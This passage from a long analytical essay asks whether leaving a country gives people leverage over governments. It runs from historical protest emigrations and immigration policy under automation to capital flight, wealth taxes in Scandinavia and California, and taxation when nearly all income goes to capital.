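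Mohandas Gandhi, who was allied with the Khilafat movement, had foreseen this weakness, writing of the hijrat in May that "we cannot think of bringing pressure on the Government through it". One supporter had reassured doubters that the emigration of a few hundred thousand out of many millions of Muslims would be no calamity, but by the same reasoning the government would hardly notice their absence. Qureshi's total of 60,000 emigrants was less than one in a thousand of India's roughly 70 million Muslims. Nonviolence International's *Protest emigration (hijrat)* claims that the emigrants showed their value through the economic output India lost, but the Viceroy's readiness to wait suggests that the loss did not trouble him much. The authorities did help people return, though mainly to restore order and keep the movement from reviving.

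The emigrants also asked for something the Government of India could not grant alone, since the Allied powers together decided Turkey's future. But leaving was one of the few ways people on the frontier could express an opinion. Reetz writes, "Where you cannot cast your vote you cast your lot with those leaving."

### From Gujarat into Baroda

Gandhi later adopted the method he had doubted, though without any idea of reconquest. Peasants in India had long used it. *A Time to Move* quotes the historian Romila Thapar's suggestion that in ancient India, where there was spare land to farm, peasants more often escaped heavy taxes by moving than by rebelling.

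In 1927 the Bombay government raised the land tax in Bardoli, a farming district in Gujarat, by a nominal 22 per cent. Peasants refused to pay from February 1928. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Bardoli peasants campaign against the Government of Bombay, 1928*, their main demand was an impartial inquiry into the increase. They also wanted the government to free prisoners and return confiscated land. The Bombay government could grant all of these demands itself. The two sides reached a settlement in August, which according to The Better India reduced the increase to 5.7 per cent and gave back the land. Most of the peasants had stayed at home and won by withholding money.

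In 1930 they refused to pay again, this time as part of a national campaign for self-government, and many families left. *Unrest in India* (Wairarapa Daily Times, 1930) reports that tax officers who came to seize property in a district of 222 square miles, which matches Bardoli's size, found empty villages. The villagers had moved their household goods, cattle and newly harvested rice by night into Baroda, a neighbouring state with its own Indian ruler, where British tax officers had no authority. Indian Culture describes a similar refusal in the Ahmedabad district, where the government issued an emergency ordinance on 10 June and arrested peasants and their leaders.

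Baroda was close, its people spoke the same language, and the families intended to come back. They protected what they could carry across the border, but they had to leave their land, and officials confiscated and sold some of it. After Gandhi and the Viceroy, Lord Irwin, agreed a truce in March 1931, the government returned the confiscated land it still held, but not the land it had sold. A Congress government elected in Bombay in 1937 passed a law to restore the rest.

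### Whether success followed need

| | What the ruler needed | What the leavers wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rome, 494 BC | Soldiers, immediately | Relief from debt and its penalties | Tribunes, and the soldiers returned |
| French West Africa, to 1946 | Labour, soldiers and taxes | Usually unstated | Forced labour continued until Parliament ended it |
| Hijrat, 1920 | Land revenue, and calm among Muslim soldiers | Restoration of the caliph's powers | No concession, and most returned |
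| Gujarat, 1930–31 | Land revenue, and an end to the national campaign | Self-government, and relief from the tax | Truce, and the return of unsold land |

None of these rulers made large concessions to people he could easily do without, as the dependence condition predicts. But rulers who needed their people did not always concede. France needed its subjects' labour for decades and mostly responded to departures with more compulsion, because villagers left a few at a time and it still had police to use on the rest. The Roman senate had no such force to use on its departing soldiers, because they were its army.

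In the cases where leaving brought concessions, the government could also grant what people demanded. That may matter as much as the government's need for the people who left, and four cases, one of them partly legendary, are too few to separate the two. In Gujarat, Irwin was negotiating an end to a campaign that had filled jails across India, and the families who had left for Baroda were a small part of it. Bardoli's farmers had also won more in 1928 without leaving.

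### Leaving compared with staying

People who leave escape arrest and the seizure of what they can carry. The Roman soldiers gave up very little, since they camped an hour's walk from the city with their weapons. The peasants who went to Afghanistan gave up nearly everything. Those who came home had often sold their land, and the Amir required those who stayed to become Afghan subjects and planned to enlist three regiments of them.

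Khilafat leaders seem to have thought that influence depended on staying in India. In June 1920 their committee and the main body of religious scholars decided that emigration was optional and only for common people, and that the "real workers" would stay behind to continue the agitation. The movement gained strength from August, when it began its campaign of noncooperation inside India.

Under full automation, emigrants would give up no leverage by withdrawing their work. Their most serious loss would probably be their votes, which would keep their value as long as elections decided who governs. Land would matter too, because someone without wages who owns a field or a house has something to live on, and the government must get her agreement or use force to build there. Emigrants might also lose public payments.

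Physical presence may become more important than Sharp supposed. He thought holding particular places was secondary, because nonviolent action works by changing what people are willing to do for a ruler. If a ruler no longer needs most people's cooperation, those who stay can still put pressure on him with a blockade, especially while he relies on human police to clear it, but those who have emigrated cannot.

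## Whether other countries will let people in

A threat to leave is credible only if some other government will admit the person making it, and that government decides for its own reasons. The families who left Bardoli in 1930 could save their cattle and rice because Baroda let them cross the border. In 1920, the Amir of Afghanistan suspended immigration while thousands of Indian Muslims were still on their way there.

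### A right to leave without a right to enter

Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted by the United Nations in 1948, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their own. The Soviet Union opposed this right and abstained from the vote on it, according to Utrecht University's *Article 13*. The Declaration contains no right to enter a foreign country. Article 14 comes closest, with a right "to seek and to enjoy" asylum from persecution, but it does not oblige any particular state to grant asylum. The Refugee Convention of 1951 forbids states from sending refugees back to danger, so a government that does not want refugees has a reason to stop them before they arrive, as the United States did when it intercepted Cuban rafts in 1994.

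The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who lives under a government and enjoys its protection has tacitly consented to it, since he could have gone elsewhere. David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant or craftsman has no such choice, because he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority just because he doesn't jump into the ocean and drown.

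Hume raises two further objections in the essay. Most people believe they owe allegiance from birth, so they do not think of themselves as choosing it, and some princes forbid their subjects to leave. For Hume, the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who knows a country's ruler and laws before settling there.

Hume asked whether staying in a country creates a duty to obey its government, not whether the option of leaving gives people influence over it. But his peasant also can't credibly threaten to leave. Cheap travel and translation software have since lowered the barriers in Hume's example, though governments now require a visa even from a foreigner who wants to settle under laws he knows and likes.

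### Why employers stop asking for immigrants

In *Trading Barriers*, the political scientist Margaret Peters argues that rich countries admit fewer low-skilled workers than they once did because many of the businesses that rely on those workers have lost interest in open immigration. Such businesses have been its main supporters.

She argues that when a country taxes imported cloth, its own textile mills expand and hire, wages rise, and employers in every industry press the government to admit more workers. When the country removes the tax, many mills close and the people they lay off look for jobs elsewhere, so other employers have less need of immigrants. The surviving mills may move production abroad or replace workers with machines, and either way they would rather use their political influence on other issues. The government then hears mostly from unions, taxpayers and voters who dislike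 foreigners, and restricts entry to please them.

Peters (2015) tested this in *Open Trade, Closed Borders* by scoring the immigration laws of 19 countries between 1783 and 2010 on twelve aspects, including skill requirements, quotas and deportation. She combined the scores into an index from about −2 (most closed) to 2 (most open). For each million dollars of economic output, the United States took in 8.7 immigrants at the nineteenth-century peak and 0.12 between 2000 and 2010. This ratio exaggerates the change because output per person has grown so much, but the laws also became stricter.

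After Peters controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them in the same year, a fall in the average tariff from 17 to 4 per cent was associated with a drop of 0.39 on the index, about half a standard deviation. The link appears in most of the historical periods she examined separately. For the period since the early 1970s, it is statistically significant only if she leaves out Argentina, which opened both its trade and its borders after military rule ended in 1983.

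Peters's evidence on machines is thinner than her evidence on trade. Immigration policy became stricter the longer a country had been in the data, which she thinks may reflect the spread of labour-saving technology, although many other things changed over those two centuries. Direct measures of technology exist for only a few countries, and they are consistent with this explanation. Her book adds evidence from American industries. Caruana-Galizia (2017), in *Book Review*, reports that industries became less supportive of low-skilled immigration when they lost tariff protection, when they could easily move abroad, and when they replaced workers with technology. He found the research solid but thought she sometimes played down hostility to foreigners, union pressure and worries about welfare spending.

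If robots could do the work of carers, builders and fruit pickers, then by this argument the employers who now lobby for immigration would stop doing so. Immigrants already in the country might still lobby for their relatives. But in the rich countries Peters studied, higher past immigration was associated with stricter immigration policy after the early 1970s, so immigrants do not seem able to replace employers as a lobby.

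### American farms after the braceros

In this account, employers lose interest in immigrants once they have machines. The order was reversed on American farms in the 1960s, where the government shut immigrants out first and farmers then adopted machines.

From 1942 to 1964 the United States allowed farmers to hire Mexican seasonal workers, known as braceros, on contracts that usually lasted six weeks to six months. Almost half a million came each year at the programme's height. The Kennedy administration made them much more expensive to hire in 1962, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. Both administrations wanted to raise American farm workers' wages and employment.

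Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compiled records of where braceros had worked to test whether excluding these Mexican farm workers raised wages. Braceros had made up about a third of seasonal farm labour in six states, including California and Texas. If removing them had made labour scarce, wages there should have risen faster than in states that had never had braceros, but they rose more slowly. The number of domestic farm workers did not measurably increase either, and illegal migration did not immediately surge to fill the gap.

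Growers changed how they farmed, or what they grew. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers had bought it. They adopted it rapidly as soon as the braceros left, while growers in Ohio, who had hardly used braceros, did not. Cotton and sugar beet growers also mechanised faster where they had lost more workers. No comparable machine existed for asparagus, lettuce, celery or fresh strawberries, and production of those crops fell for years in the states that had relied most on braceros. The version that Clemens and colleagues published in 2018 also found no measurable gain for American workers.

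More recent research on robots suggests a similar response. A study summarised by IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, found that a one-percentage-point rise in the share of non-Western migrants made firms 7 per cent less likely to adopt robots. Restriction and automation may therefore reinforce each other, because employers who buy machines when a government closes the border then have less reason to ask the government to reopen it.

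The farms still needed workers, however. Illegal migration from Mexico rose sharply in the 1970s, and the American government now certifies more than 300,000 seasonal farm jobs a year for foreign workers. As long as machines can do only some of the work, employers will want immigrants for the rest.

### AI as a reason to admit fewer people

Some politicians already argue for using machines in place of migrants. In November 2024 Chris Philp, home affairs spokesman for Britain's Conservative opposition, called for more automation so that countries would not need to "import large numbers of low-wage migrants", according to HR Magazine's *‘Hire robots instead of migrant workers’, minister says*. The Adam Smith Institute's *Robots and AI will replace cheap, low-skilled labour* argues that employers who can easily hire cheap workers have little reason to buy expensive robots. It acknowledges that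 human carers are far harder to replace than warehouse staff, and that restricting immigration would raise the price of some services.

The best-known claim about AI and immigration comes from Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, an American company that sells data analysis and AI software to governments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he said that current trends made it "hard to imagine why we should have large-scale immigration", except for people with very specialised skills (Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026)). Karp has a financial interest in this forecast, because Palantir earns more if governments expect AI to replace workers, and its customers include the American agency that deports immigrants.

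Karp's conclusion also follows only if enough of the office workers whom AI displaces can and will retrain for technical jobs. Munis (2026), in *Palantir CEO says AI 'will destroy' humanities jobs*, reports that in the same conversation Karp predicted "more than enough jobs" for citizens, especially those with vocational training, and praised technicians at a battery company as hard to replace. A country with more technical jobs than citizens to fill them would normally look for technicians abroad.

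AI could instead change which immigrants a country wants. PoliticsHome's *Artificial intelligence demands rethink of skilled immigration policy* points out that a solicitor's work may be easier to automate than a fruit picker's, because picking fruit takes dexterity and much legal work applies rules to information. On that reasoning, governments should give more weight to manual skill and less to academic training. According to Fortune (2026), the head of a construction firm in Luxembourg similarly told researchers from the bank UBS that "AI can't build a wall", though he expected robots to do so eventually.

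Automation can also make entry less valuable. *The Impact of Technological Change on Immigration and Immigrants* (2023), a study of Germany, found that industrial robots lowered migrants' wages at every skill level. If people expect to earn less abroad, their threat to leave is weaker, even if the border stays open.

### Who could still get in during 2025 and 2026

Several ageing countries kept recruiting foreign workers. In 2024 Japan more than doubled its ceiling for one class of foreign worker, to 820,000 over five years, although it is among the heaviest users of robots. In June 2025 Italy's government, which had campaigned against illegal immigration, approved nearly 500,000 work visas for 2026 to 2028. Frontier Economics' *Dreams and reality* describes Spain as perhaps the country most willing to say it will need newcomers to "fill the gaps" as its workforce shrinks. In the tariff argument,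 employers lost interest in immigrants because laid-off workers filled the vacancies. There may be too few such workers in a country where more people retire than start work.

Governments may refuse foreign workers even when they need them. In July 2025 Britain stopped care homes from recruiting new staff abroad, although the sector in England had more than 100,000 vacancies. At the same time it limited most skilled-worker visas to graduate-level jobs, the opposite of what PoliticsHome had recommended.

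In September 2025 the United States began to charge heavily for entry. President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions to bring in specialists from abroad under the H-1B visa. Few employers will pay that for an ordinary programmer, though some may for an exceptional one. On the same day, he ordered officials to create a "Gold Card", which offers residence to a foreigner who gives the government $1 million.

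Other governments became less willing to sell entry. In April 2025 Spain stopped offering residence visas to foreigners who bought property worth at least €500,000, partly because voters blamed the scheme for high house prices. The same month, the European Union's highest court ruled that Malta could not sell citizenship. The United Arab Emirates still offers ten-year visas to people who buy property worth two million dirhams, about $545,000. Karp's forecast had not come true by 2026, but nearly all these schemes were for people with useful work to offer or money to spend.

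### The case for more competition between governments

In 1956, the economist Charles Tiebout set out the classic model of competition for residents. He imagined many towns, each with its own mix of taxes and services. Families move to the town that suits them best. A town that wastes money or neglects its schools loses residents, so towns learn what people want without anyone voting or protesting.

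The legal scholar Ilya Somin extends this to countries and calls it "foot voting". A single ballot almost never decides an election, but a person who moves gets the government she chose, so she has good reason to learn about it first. In *Why Digital Exit Rights Are Not Enough*, published in Cato Unbound, he writes that about a third of the world's people live under authoritarian governments, and that for most of them moving abroad is probably the only political choice they will ever have. The same person may also produce far more in the United States than in Haiti, and Somin cites estimates that free migration would roughly double world output.

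Somin also answers Hirschman's worry that the departure of the most vocal people leaves everyone else worse off. He thinks this happens only if the leavers alone could have forced a reform, preferred to go even though they would have succeeded, and had options that the rest lacked. He doubts that people who could get what they want at home would go to the trouble of moving. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, however, some people leave even though a complaint would have succeeded. Somin also argues that a government may reform on its own initiative to keep the taxes of those who might leave. He reports that when American parents can use public money at private schools, the public schools they might leave tend to improve.

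Some people want to create new places to move to. In 2009 the economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities, which a poor country would build on empty land under new rules, possibly with a richer country's help in enforcing them. Nobody would have to live there, so the city would have to attract people by governing well. In 2022 the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan proposed the network state, in which an online community raises money, buys land in various parts of the world and eventually seeks recognition from existing governments.

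The founders of a new city have a stronger motive to welcome people than the government of an old country does. They own land that is worth little until people live there, and the city has no existing citizens who would have to share their pensions or hospitals with newcomers. One well-run city that took anyone and could keep growing would be enough to create competition, because people everywhere could credibly threaten to leave.

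Existing governments still control the land on which people might build new cities. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed largely self-governing zones, and investors began to build one, called Próspera, on the island of Roatán. A new Congress repealed the law in 2022, and the Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. The company behind Próspera demanded nearly $11 billion in compensation. Próspera's residents still depended on a national government that many of them had hoped to avoid.

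### Residents who bring neither work nor capital

Tiebout assumed that everyone lives on dividends, to keep jobs from influencing where people live. Towns in his model want residents because they bring their income with them and pay for services. If machines did all the work and everyone owned a share of them, towns and countries could compete for residents much as he described, but they would have no such reason to compete for people who owned nothing.

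American suburbs already do this. Many forbid small houses or require large plots, which keeps out families who would pay less in property tax than their children's schooling costs. The economist Bruce Hamilton showed in 1975 that such rules help Tiebout's model work, because without them poorer families would move into rich towns and use services that others paid for. Somin counts restrictive zoning among the worst obstacles to moving. He estimates that removing it and unnecessary occupational licensing would raise American output by at least 9 per cent.

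That gain, like the doubling of world output, comes from people working where they are more productive. If machines did the work, a move from Haiti to the United States would add almost nothing to what either country produced. Migrants might still be safer and freer, so Somin's argument from liberty would hold. That argument gives them a strong reason to move, but it doesn't give the destination country a reason to compete for them.

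Great wealth might make countries more generous. Suppose a state with ten million people draws 1,000 billion a year from machines and divides it equally, giving each person 100,000. If it admits a million people who own nothing and gives them equal shares, everyone's share falls to about 90,900. That is a loss of 9 per cent, however rich the state is. If it gives each newcomer only 8,000 a year, the cost is 800 for each existing citizen, or 0.8 per cent.

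A very rich state could thus afford to admit many people as long as it did not give them the same status as its citizens. The Gulf monarchies have long admitted foreigners on unequal terms, though they did so for their labour. Someone living abroad on an allowance of this kind might be better off than at home, which would make her threat to leave credible. Once abroad, she would depend entirely on her hosts, who would lose nothing if she moved on.

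A country may also want people whose income comes from elsewhere, just as a school may want a pupil with no money of her own if public money follows her there. Panama grants residence to foreigners with a lifetime pension of at least $1,000 a month, and does not need them to work. If people had income from shares or an international fund that they could collect anywhere, countries would have a reason to compete for them. An allowance from their own government would be less reliable, because a government that was glad to see them go could stop paying once they left.

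Governments sometimes admit people for reasons that have little to do with money. Peters notes that settler countries such as Argentina and Australia used immigration to strengthen their hold on territory, and that France admitted foreigners to increase its population in the age of mass armies. West Germany took in East Germans as fellow nationals, and Israel admits Jews from any country. European Union countries have sheltered more than four million Ukrainians since 2022, out of sympathy and because they wanted Russia to fail. Automation would not remove most of these motives, but they help only particular groups at particular times. People could not count on them without a state that sees them as its own or a war that matters to other countries.

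A country that admitted everyone while others closed their borders would also receive the people the others refused, so even a generous government would have a reason to limit numbers.

### Countries without income from AI

By one count, 193 countries have no company that builds the most advanced AI models. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that people in these countries have more to fear than Americans do. American voters can press their government to tax the AI companies and share the proceeds, but voters in Portugal or Kenya cannot. Access to the technology may also become uncertain. Anthropic first limited its Mythos model to American organisations. When it planned to offer the model to more users in 2026, the American government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power.

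Leicht expects these countries to fall further behind the countries that led in AI, but not to collapse. They would keep a workforce and industry, and might even grow steadily. He advises them to offer land and electricity for data centres in return for secure access to AI, and to specialise in things that AI companies will still need, such as chip-making equipment and skilled manufacturing.

His argument is about trade and power, but it has consequences for migration. The wider the gap grew, the more people would gain by moving to an AI-rich country, and the less that country would need them. If many people had to compete for few places, most could not credibly threaten to go there.

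A government outside the AI-rich countries would still depend on its people's work and taxes, so it would have a reason to keep them. Its citizens would be like Hume's peasant, whose prince needed him but knew that he could not leave. The citizens of an AI-rich country might be able to leave, because poorer countries could still use their work, but their own government would hardly miss them. Engineers who could build chip-making machines would be an exception, because other countries would offer them jobs and their own government would badly want to keep them.

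Countries that still needed workers could also compete with one another for them. A citizen of the European Union may already live and work in any of its 27 member states, so an EU government that mistreated its workers could lose them to its neighbours even if the United States admitted nobody. But after three months, a member state may refuse residence to citizens of other member states who are neither working nor looking for work and cannot support themselves.

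## Capital flight as a check on government

Money can usually cross borders more easily than people can, so capital flight may restrain a government even when most of its people have nowhere to go. In the tax version of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, an investor keeps her taxes low because she can move her assets abroad. Political writers noticed this power in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, as more of Europe's wealth took the form of coin, shares and merchants' paper.

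### Wealth that a ruler could not seize

The English theorist James Harrington argued in *Oceana* (1656) that a country's form of government depended on who owned its land. When critics asked why he had ignored money, he compared riches to trained hawks and said money was the quickest to fly off, so no prince could rely on it to pay an army.

Montesquieu thought it was an advantage that capital could easily move abroad. His example was the bill of exchange, a merchant's written order to a partner in another city to pay someone a given sum. A trader who feared that the king would take his silver could buy a bill and collect the money abroad. Montesquieu credited the invention to Jewish merchants whom medieval kings had repeatedly robbed, an origin that historians now regard as a legend. In the passage that Hirschman quotes, "the richest trader had only invisible wealth which could be sent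 everywhere". Montesquieu argued that rulers then gained little from sudden seizures and had to govern more wisely than they had intended. The Scottish economist James Steuart agreed in 1767 that a statesman who could not seize private wealth had to use skill as well as force.

Adam Smith applied the idea to taxation. Anyone can see how much land a person has, and land cannot be moved, but the owner of stock, by which Smith meant capital, can hide how much he has and take it elsewhere. Smith called him "properly a citizen of the world". If officials pried into his affairs to tax him heavily, he would move his stock and end the industry it had supported. Governments that tried to tax capital had therefore settled for loose estimates of it.

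Capital is much harder to hide now. Banks and stock exchanges in Scandinavia report most people's holdings directly to the tax authorities, and American regulators publish the shareholdings of company founders. But owners can still move, and most countries tax wealth according to where its owner lives. A founder who wants to escape such a tax therefore often moves abroad and leaves her company where it is.

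### From restraint to veto

The eighteenth-century writers had in mind a king who seized property on a whim. By 1978 Hirschman thought that capital often fled instead because a government planned to tax the privileges of the rich or spread the gains from growth more evenly. Owners who can move their capital make such reforms more expensive and can sometimes block them, even when an elected parliament proposes them. Hirschman considered this a serious threat to capitalism's ability to reform itself.

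Hirschman expected capital flight to matter least in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners feel they have nowhere else to go. They would turn to voice, spending money to influence public opinion and accepting some reforms to show that the system could correct itself. In smaller and poorer countries, capital would leave and reform would fail. He thought this might explain why anticapitalist revolutions had broken out there and not in Britain or the United States, but he admitted that this did not fit an important group of small countries.

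Capital's power to leave may also have helped to create parliaments. In *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985), the political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued that rulers had to bargain for revenue from movable wealth. Suppose a king taxes land worth 100 and trade worth 100 at 20 per cent each. The land yields 20, but half the trade disappears and the rest yields 10. If the merchants offer to trade openly and pay in full in return for a say in when the king goes to war, he gains 10 by agreeing. He has no such reason to consult the landowners. Bates and Lien concluded that rulers gave the most influence to people whose wealth shrank most when taxed.

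On this account, the first people to gain political influence were those with something to withdraw. Others gained it later, if at all, when they were admitted to the institutions that the bargain had produced. Modern wealth taxes reverse this order, because people who already have the vote are trying to tax those who can leave.

### How many of the rich leave

Famous cases of people leaving to avoid tax prove little, because they leave out the rich people who stayed. *Taxation and Migration*, a review by Kleven, Landais and two other economists, gives the example of the Rolling Stones, who left England for France in the early 1970s, when Britain's top tax rates were exceptionally high. Earlier research by Kleven, Landais and others had found that foreigners respond to taxes far more than natives do. In the 1990s Denmark began to offer highly paid foreigners a low flat tax for three years,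 and the number of foreigners earning enough to qualify roughly doubled relative to the number earning slightly too little. Foreign footballers in Europe moved readily to countries with lower taxes, but few players left their home country for this reason.

Sweden's unexpected abolition of its wealth tax in 2007 provides unusually good evidence on how such taxes affect emigration. The tax had been 1.5 per cent a year on household wealth above a threshold. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025), in *Taxing Top Wealth*, compared households that had paid it with somewhat less wealthy ones that had not. After the repeal, the wealthy became about 30 per cent less likely to leave, but so few had been leaving each year that the effect on their total number was small. Raising the tax rate by one percentage point would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent in the long run. Danish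 reforms in the 1980s and 1990s had similar effects.

When an entrepreneur subject to the wealth tax left Sweden, employment in her businesses fell by 33 per cent, mostly because some of them closed. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45 per cent of the closed firms, and most of their workers suffered little lasting harm. Combining these results, Jakobsen and colleagues estimated that the departures caused by an extra percentage point of wealth tax would reduce national employment by 0.02 per cent and output by 0.10 per cent.

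They also calculated that for every extra dollar of wealth tax, the government would lose 22 cents to departures and 54 cents to people who stayed but saved less, rearranged their assets or evaded the tax. If the two losses add up, the government keeps about 24 cents.

The Swedish wealth tax exempted private companies in which the owner held more than a quarter of the shares. Many of the entrepreneurs with the most to lose from the tax therefore paid nothing on their main asset, and taxing those shares might have driven more entrepreneurs to emigrate.

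### Norway after 2022

Norway's wealth tax includes private companies. In 2022 a new government raised the top rate from 0.85 to 1.1 per cent a year and increased the tax on dividends from about 32 to 35 per cent. *Curbing Tax Flight?* (Blandhol 2025) compares households worth more than 100 million kroner (about $10 million) with households worth 15 to 25 million, whose average wealth tax rate hardly changed. The share of the richer group that left the country rose from 0.2 per cent a year to more than 2 per cent in 2022. Those who left had paid about 2.3 per cent of all wealth tax the year before. About 40 per cent of them owned firms, and those firms' revenues fell by 12.6 per cent relative to the revenues of firms whose owners stayed.

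Billionaires who have moved abroad and heirs who live there hold 55 per cent of the wealth of Norway's 400 richest people, according to Világgazdaság's *Van egy ország, ahonnan 300 milliárdos és milliomos menekült el* (2026), a Hungarian report on figures from the Norwegian business magazine Kapital. But some of them left long before the tax rise. The shipping magnate John Fredriksen, for example, became a citizen of Cyprus in 2006.

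The economist Marius Ring's results, as Minfin's *Норвегия повысила налог на богатство* (2026) reports them, suggest that the reforms caused between 74 and 98 wealthy people to emigrate. Wealth tax revenue rose by about 71.5 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 75.1 per cent if none of them had left. Ring found no significant fall in investment by firms whose owners pay the tax. The government lost little revenue from these departures partly because so many others paid the tax. According to Money.bg's *105 от най-богатите норвежци напускат страната*, nearly 672,000 people, about 12 per cent of the population, paid it in 2023.

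Blandhol's long-run estimate is far more pessimistic. In her model, which includes people's decisions about saving and where to run their firms, the reform eventually reduces wealth tax revenue by more than 80 per cent, mainly because entrepreneurs keep leaving. Ring's data cover only four years, so they cannot rule this out. If 2 per cent of a group left every year and nobody replaced them, a third would be gone after 20 years, but the loss would be much smaller if 2022 was a single rush.

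The evidence so far fits a rush better. Most of the departures Ring studied were in 2022 and 2023, according to Dagens PS's *Ny studie*. But the government made leaving more expensive in 2024, so later figures cannot show how many people would otherwise have left.

People move more readily when they do not have to leave the country. In 2021 Bø, a municipality in northern Norway, cut its part of the wealth tax. According to the Cato Institute's *Even Where They Still Exist, Wealth Taxes Are Costly*, the response implied that a cut of one percentage point raises average taxable wealth there by 60 per cent, largely because wealthy people moved in. The Cato Institute opposes wealth taxes, but the result also supports Hirschman's point about size. A small municipality within a country faces much more competition than a whole country does.

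### California's billionaire tax

California's economy is larger than those of most countries, but its residents can move freely to other states, such as Texas. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the worldwide wealth of billionaires, payable over five years. A health workers' union proposed the tax to replace federal money that Congress had cut from health insurance for poor people.

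The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026. Its backers published the final text on 26 November 2025, so a billionaire had about five weeks to move. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, regarded the date as the main protection against flight. They estimated from research on state inheritance taxes that a similar tax announced well in advance could have lost 21 per cent of its base to departures. Saez had advised the measure's designers without pay.

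Munis (2026), in *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax*, reported that six of the state's 214 billionaires were widely believed to have left in time to avoid the tax. Together they would have owed about $27 billion. Boll and colleagues doubted that many had succeeded, because California tests whether people have really cut their ties to the state, which takes more than a few weeks. They expected the tax to raise about $100 billion. A Stanford study reported by CBS News estimated about $30 billion, partly because it counted $540 billion of wealth as already gone.

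Income tax was also in dispute. California's billionaires pay the state about $3.2 billion in income tax a year, or 0.2 per cent of their wealth. Boll and colleagues calculated that if all of them left, the state would take 25 years to lose as much income tax as the 5 per cent tax would raise. They objected that the Stanford study treated a one-time tax as if it would drive people away permanently, when owners who expected no further tax would have no reason to stay away. But owners had some reason to expect another. According to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026), the union said minutes before the polls closed that it planned to try again in 2028 if the legislature did not act.

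Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had publicly moved out of the state and given $102 million to the campaign against the tax. Because the qualifying date had passed, leaving might not spare him the tax, but his money could still help defeat it. The committee opposing the tax raised more than $333 million, as WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports, and opponents outspent supporters ten to one. Hirschman had predicted that owners would use voice where they could not leave, and California had made it very hard to escape this tax by leaving.

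Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which forbids retroactive taxes and new state taxes on financial assets. The state can therefore no longer surprise billionaires with such taxes unless voters change the law. But in the same election, Californians indefinitely extended a higher income tax on people earning more than $371,000, and voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income over $1 million. Many voters were apparently willing to tax the rich, so the defeat is weak evidence that the threat of departure alone decides what governments can do. The effect of that threat is also impossible to separate from the effects of campaign spending and of opposition from Governor Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union and doctors.

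Newsom said he preferred to tax billionaires at the federal level. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a billionaire who moves from California to Florida or Switzerland would still owe a federal wealth tax. To avoid it, he would have to give up his citizenship, and he might then have to pay another tax for doing so.

### Taxes on leaving

An exit tax charges people who emigrate for gains on assets they have not yet sold. Norway's finance ministry estimated that people who left in 2022 and 2023 took about $15 billion of untaxed income with them, which would have yielded more than $5 billion in tax. The government then tightened its exit tax rules.

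Norway now charges people who emigrate about 37.8 per cent of their unrealised gains above three million kroner. A founder who leaves after her shares have risen by 103 million kroner owes 37.8 million, even if she has sold nothing. She can pay over 12 years, but 70 per cent of any dividend she receives must go towards the debt.

In Clark and colleagues' terms, an exit tax weakens an owner's threat to leave because she gains less by going and the government receives more if she does. Like the Soviet education tax, it makes leaving more expensive, but an entrepreneur who stayed in Norway would owe similar tax when she sold her shares or took the profits out of her company. In Blandhol's model, a charge of only 1 per cent of the firm's market value is enough to reduce departures, especially among the most productive entrepreneurs, and to make the wealth tax rise increase national output overall.

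Exit taxes can also discourage people from arriving. Mondaq's *Exit Tax Reform* (2026) summarises a June 2026 report by a commission of experts and party nominees, which recommended exempting people who had lived in Norway for no more than seven of the previous ten years and lowering the compulsory payment from dividends. Most members wanted to keep the 12-year deadline if European law allowed it, but a minority warned that founders were considering leaving before they had started their companies; an exit tax cannot capture the gains of a company started abroad.

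### When nearly all income comes from capital

A government can afford to lose a few rich people today partly because it can tax everyone else's work. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, contains a formula for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce it as

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

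Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people reduce their taxable work when they keep less of what they earn. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 per cent of income, taxes on work can raise at most about 46 per cent of national income. The limit falls to under 10 per cent if capital receives 90 per cent of income, and to about 1 per cent if it receives 99 per cent. To keep spending near current levels, a government would then have to tax something else.

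Economists have often warned against taxing mobile capital because workers end up bearing the cost. Suppose investors can earn 5 per cent anywhere in the world. If one country taxes their income from capital at 20 per cent, they will invest there only in machines that earn at least 6.25 per cent before tax. The country ends up with fewer machines, its workers produce less and their wages fall. Under full automation, there would be practically no wages, so by the same reasoning the cost would shift to the owners of whatever else could not leave, mainly land and the best places to generate electricity.

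The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that under full automation, a steeply progressive tax on capital would be nearly the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In the past, machines needed workers to run them, so accumulating more machines made workers scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on further machines. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit disappears, and people who start with more capital and save more of their income can pull ahead indefinitely. The tax would have to be worldwide, because capital would leave any country that imposed it alone.

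Governments have found such coordination difficult. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinationals. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the tax's main cross-border rules.

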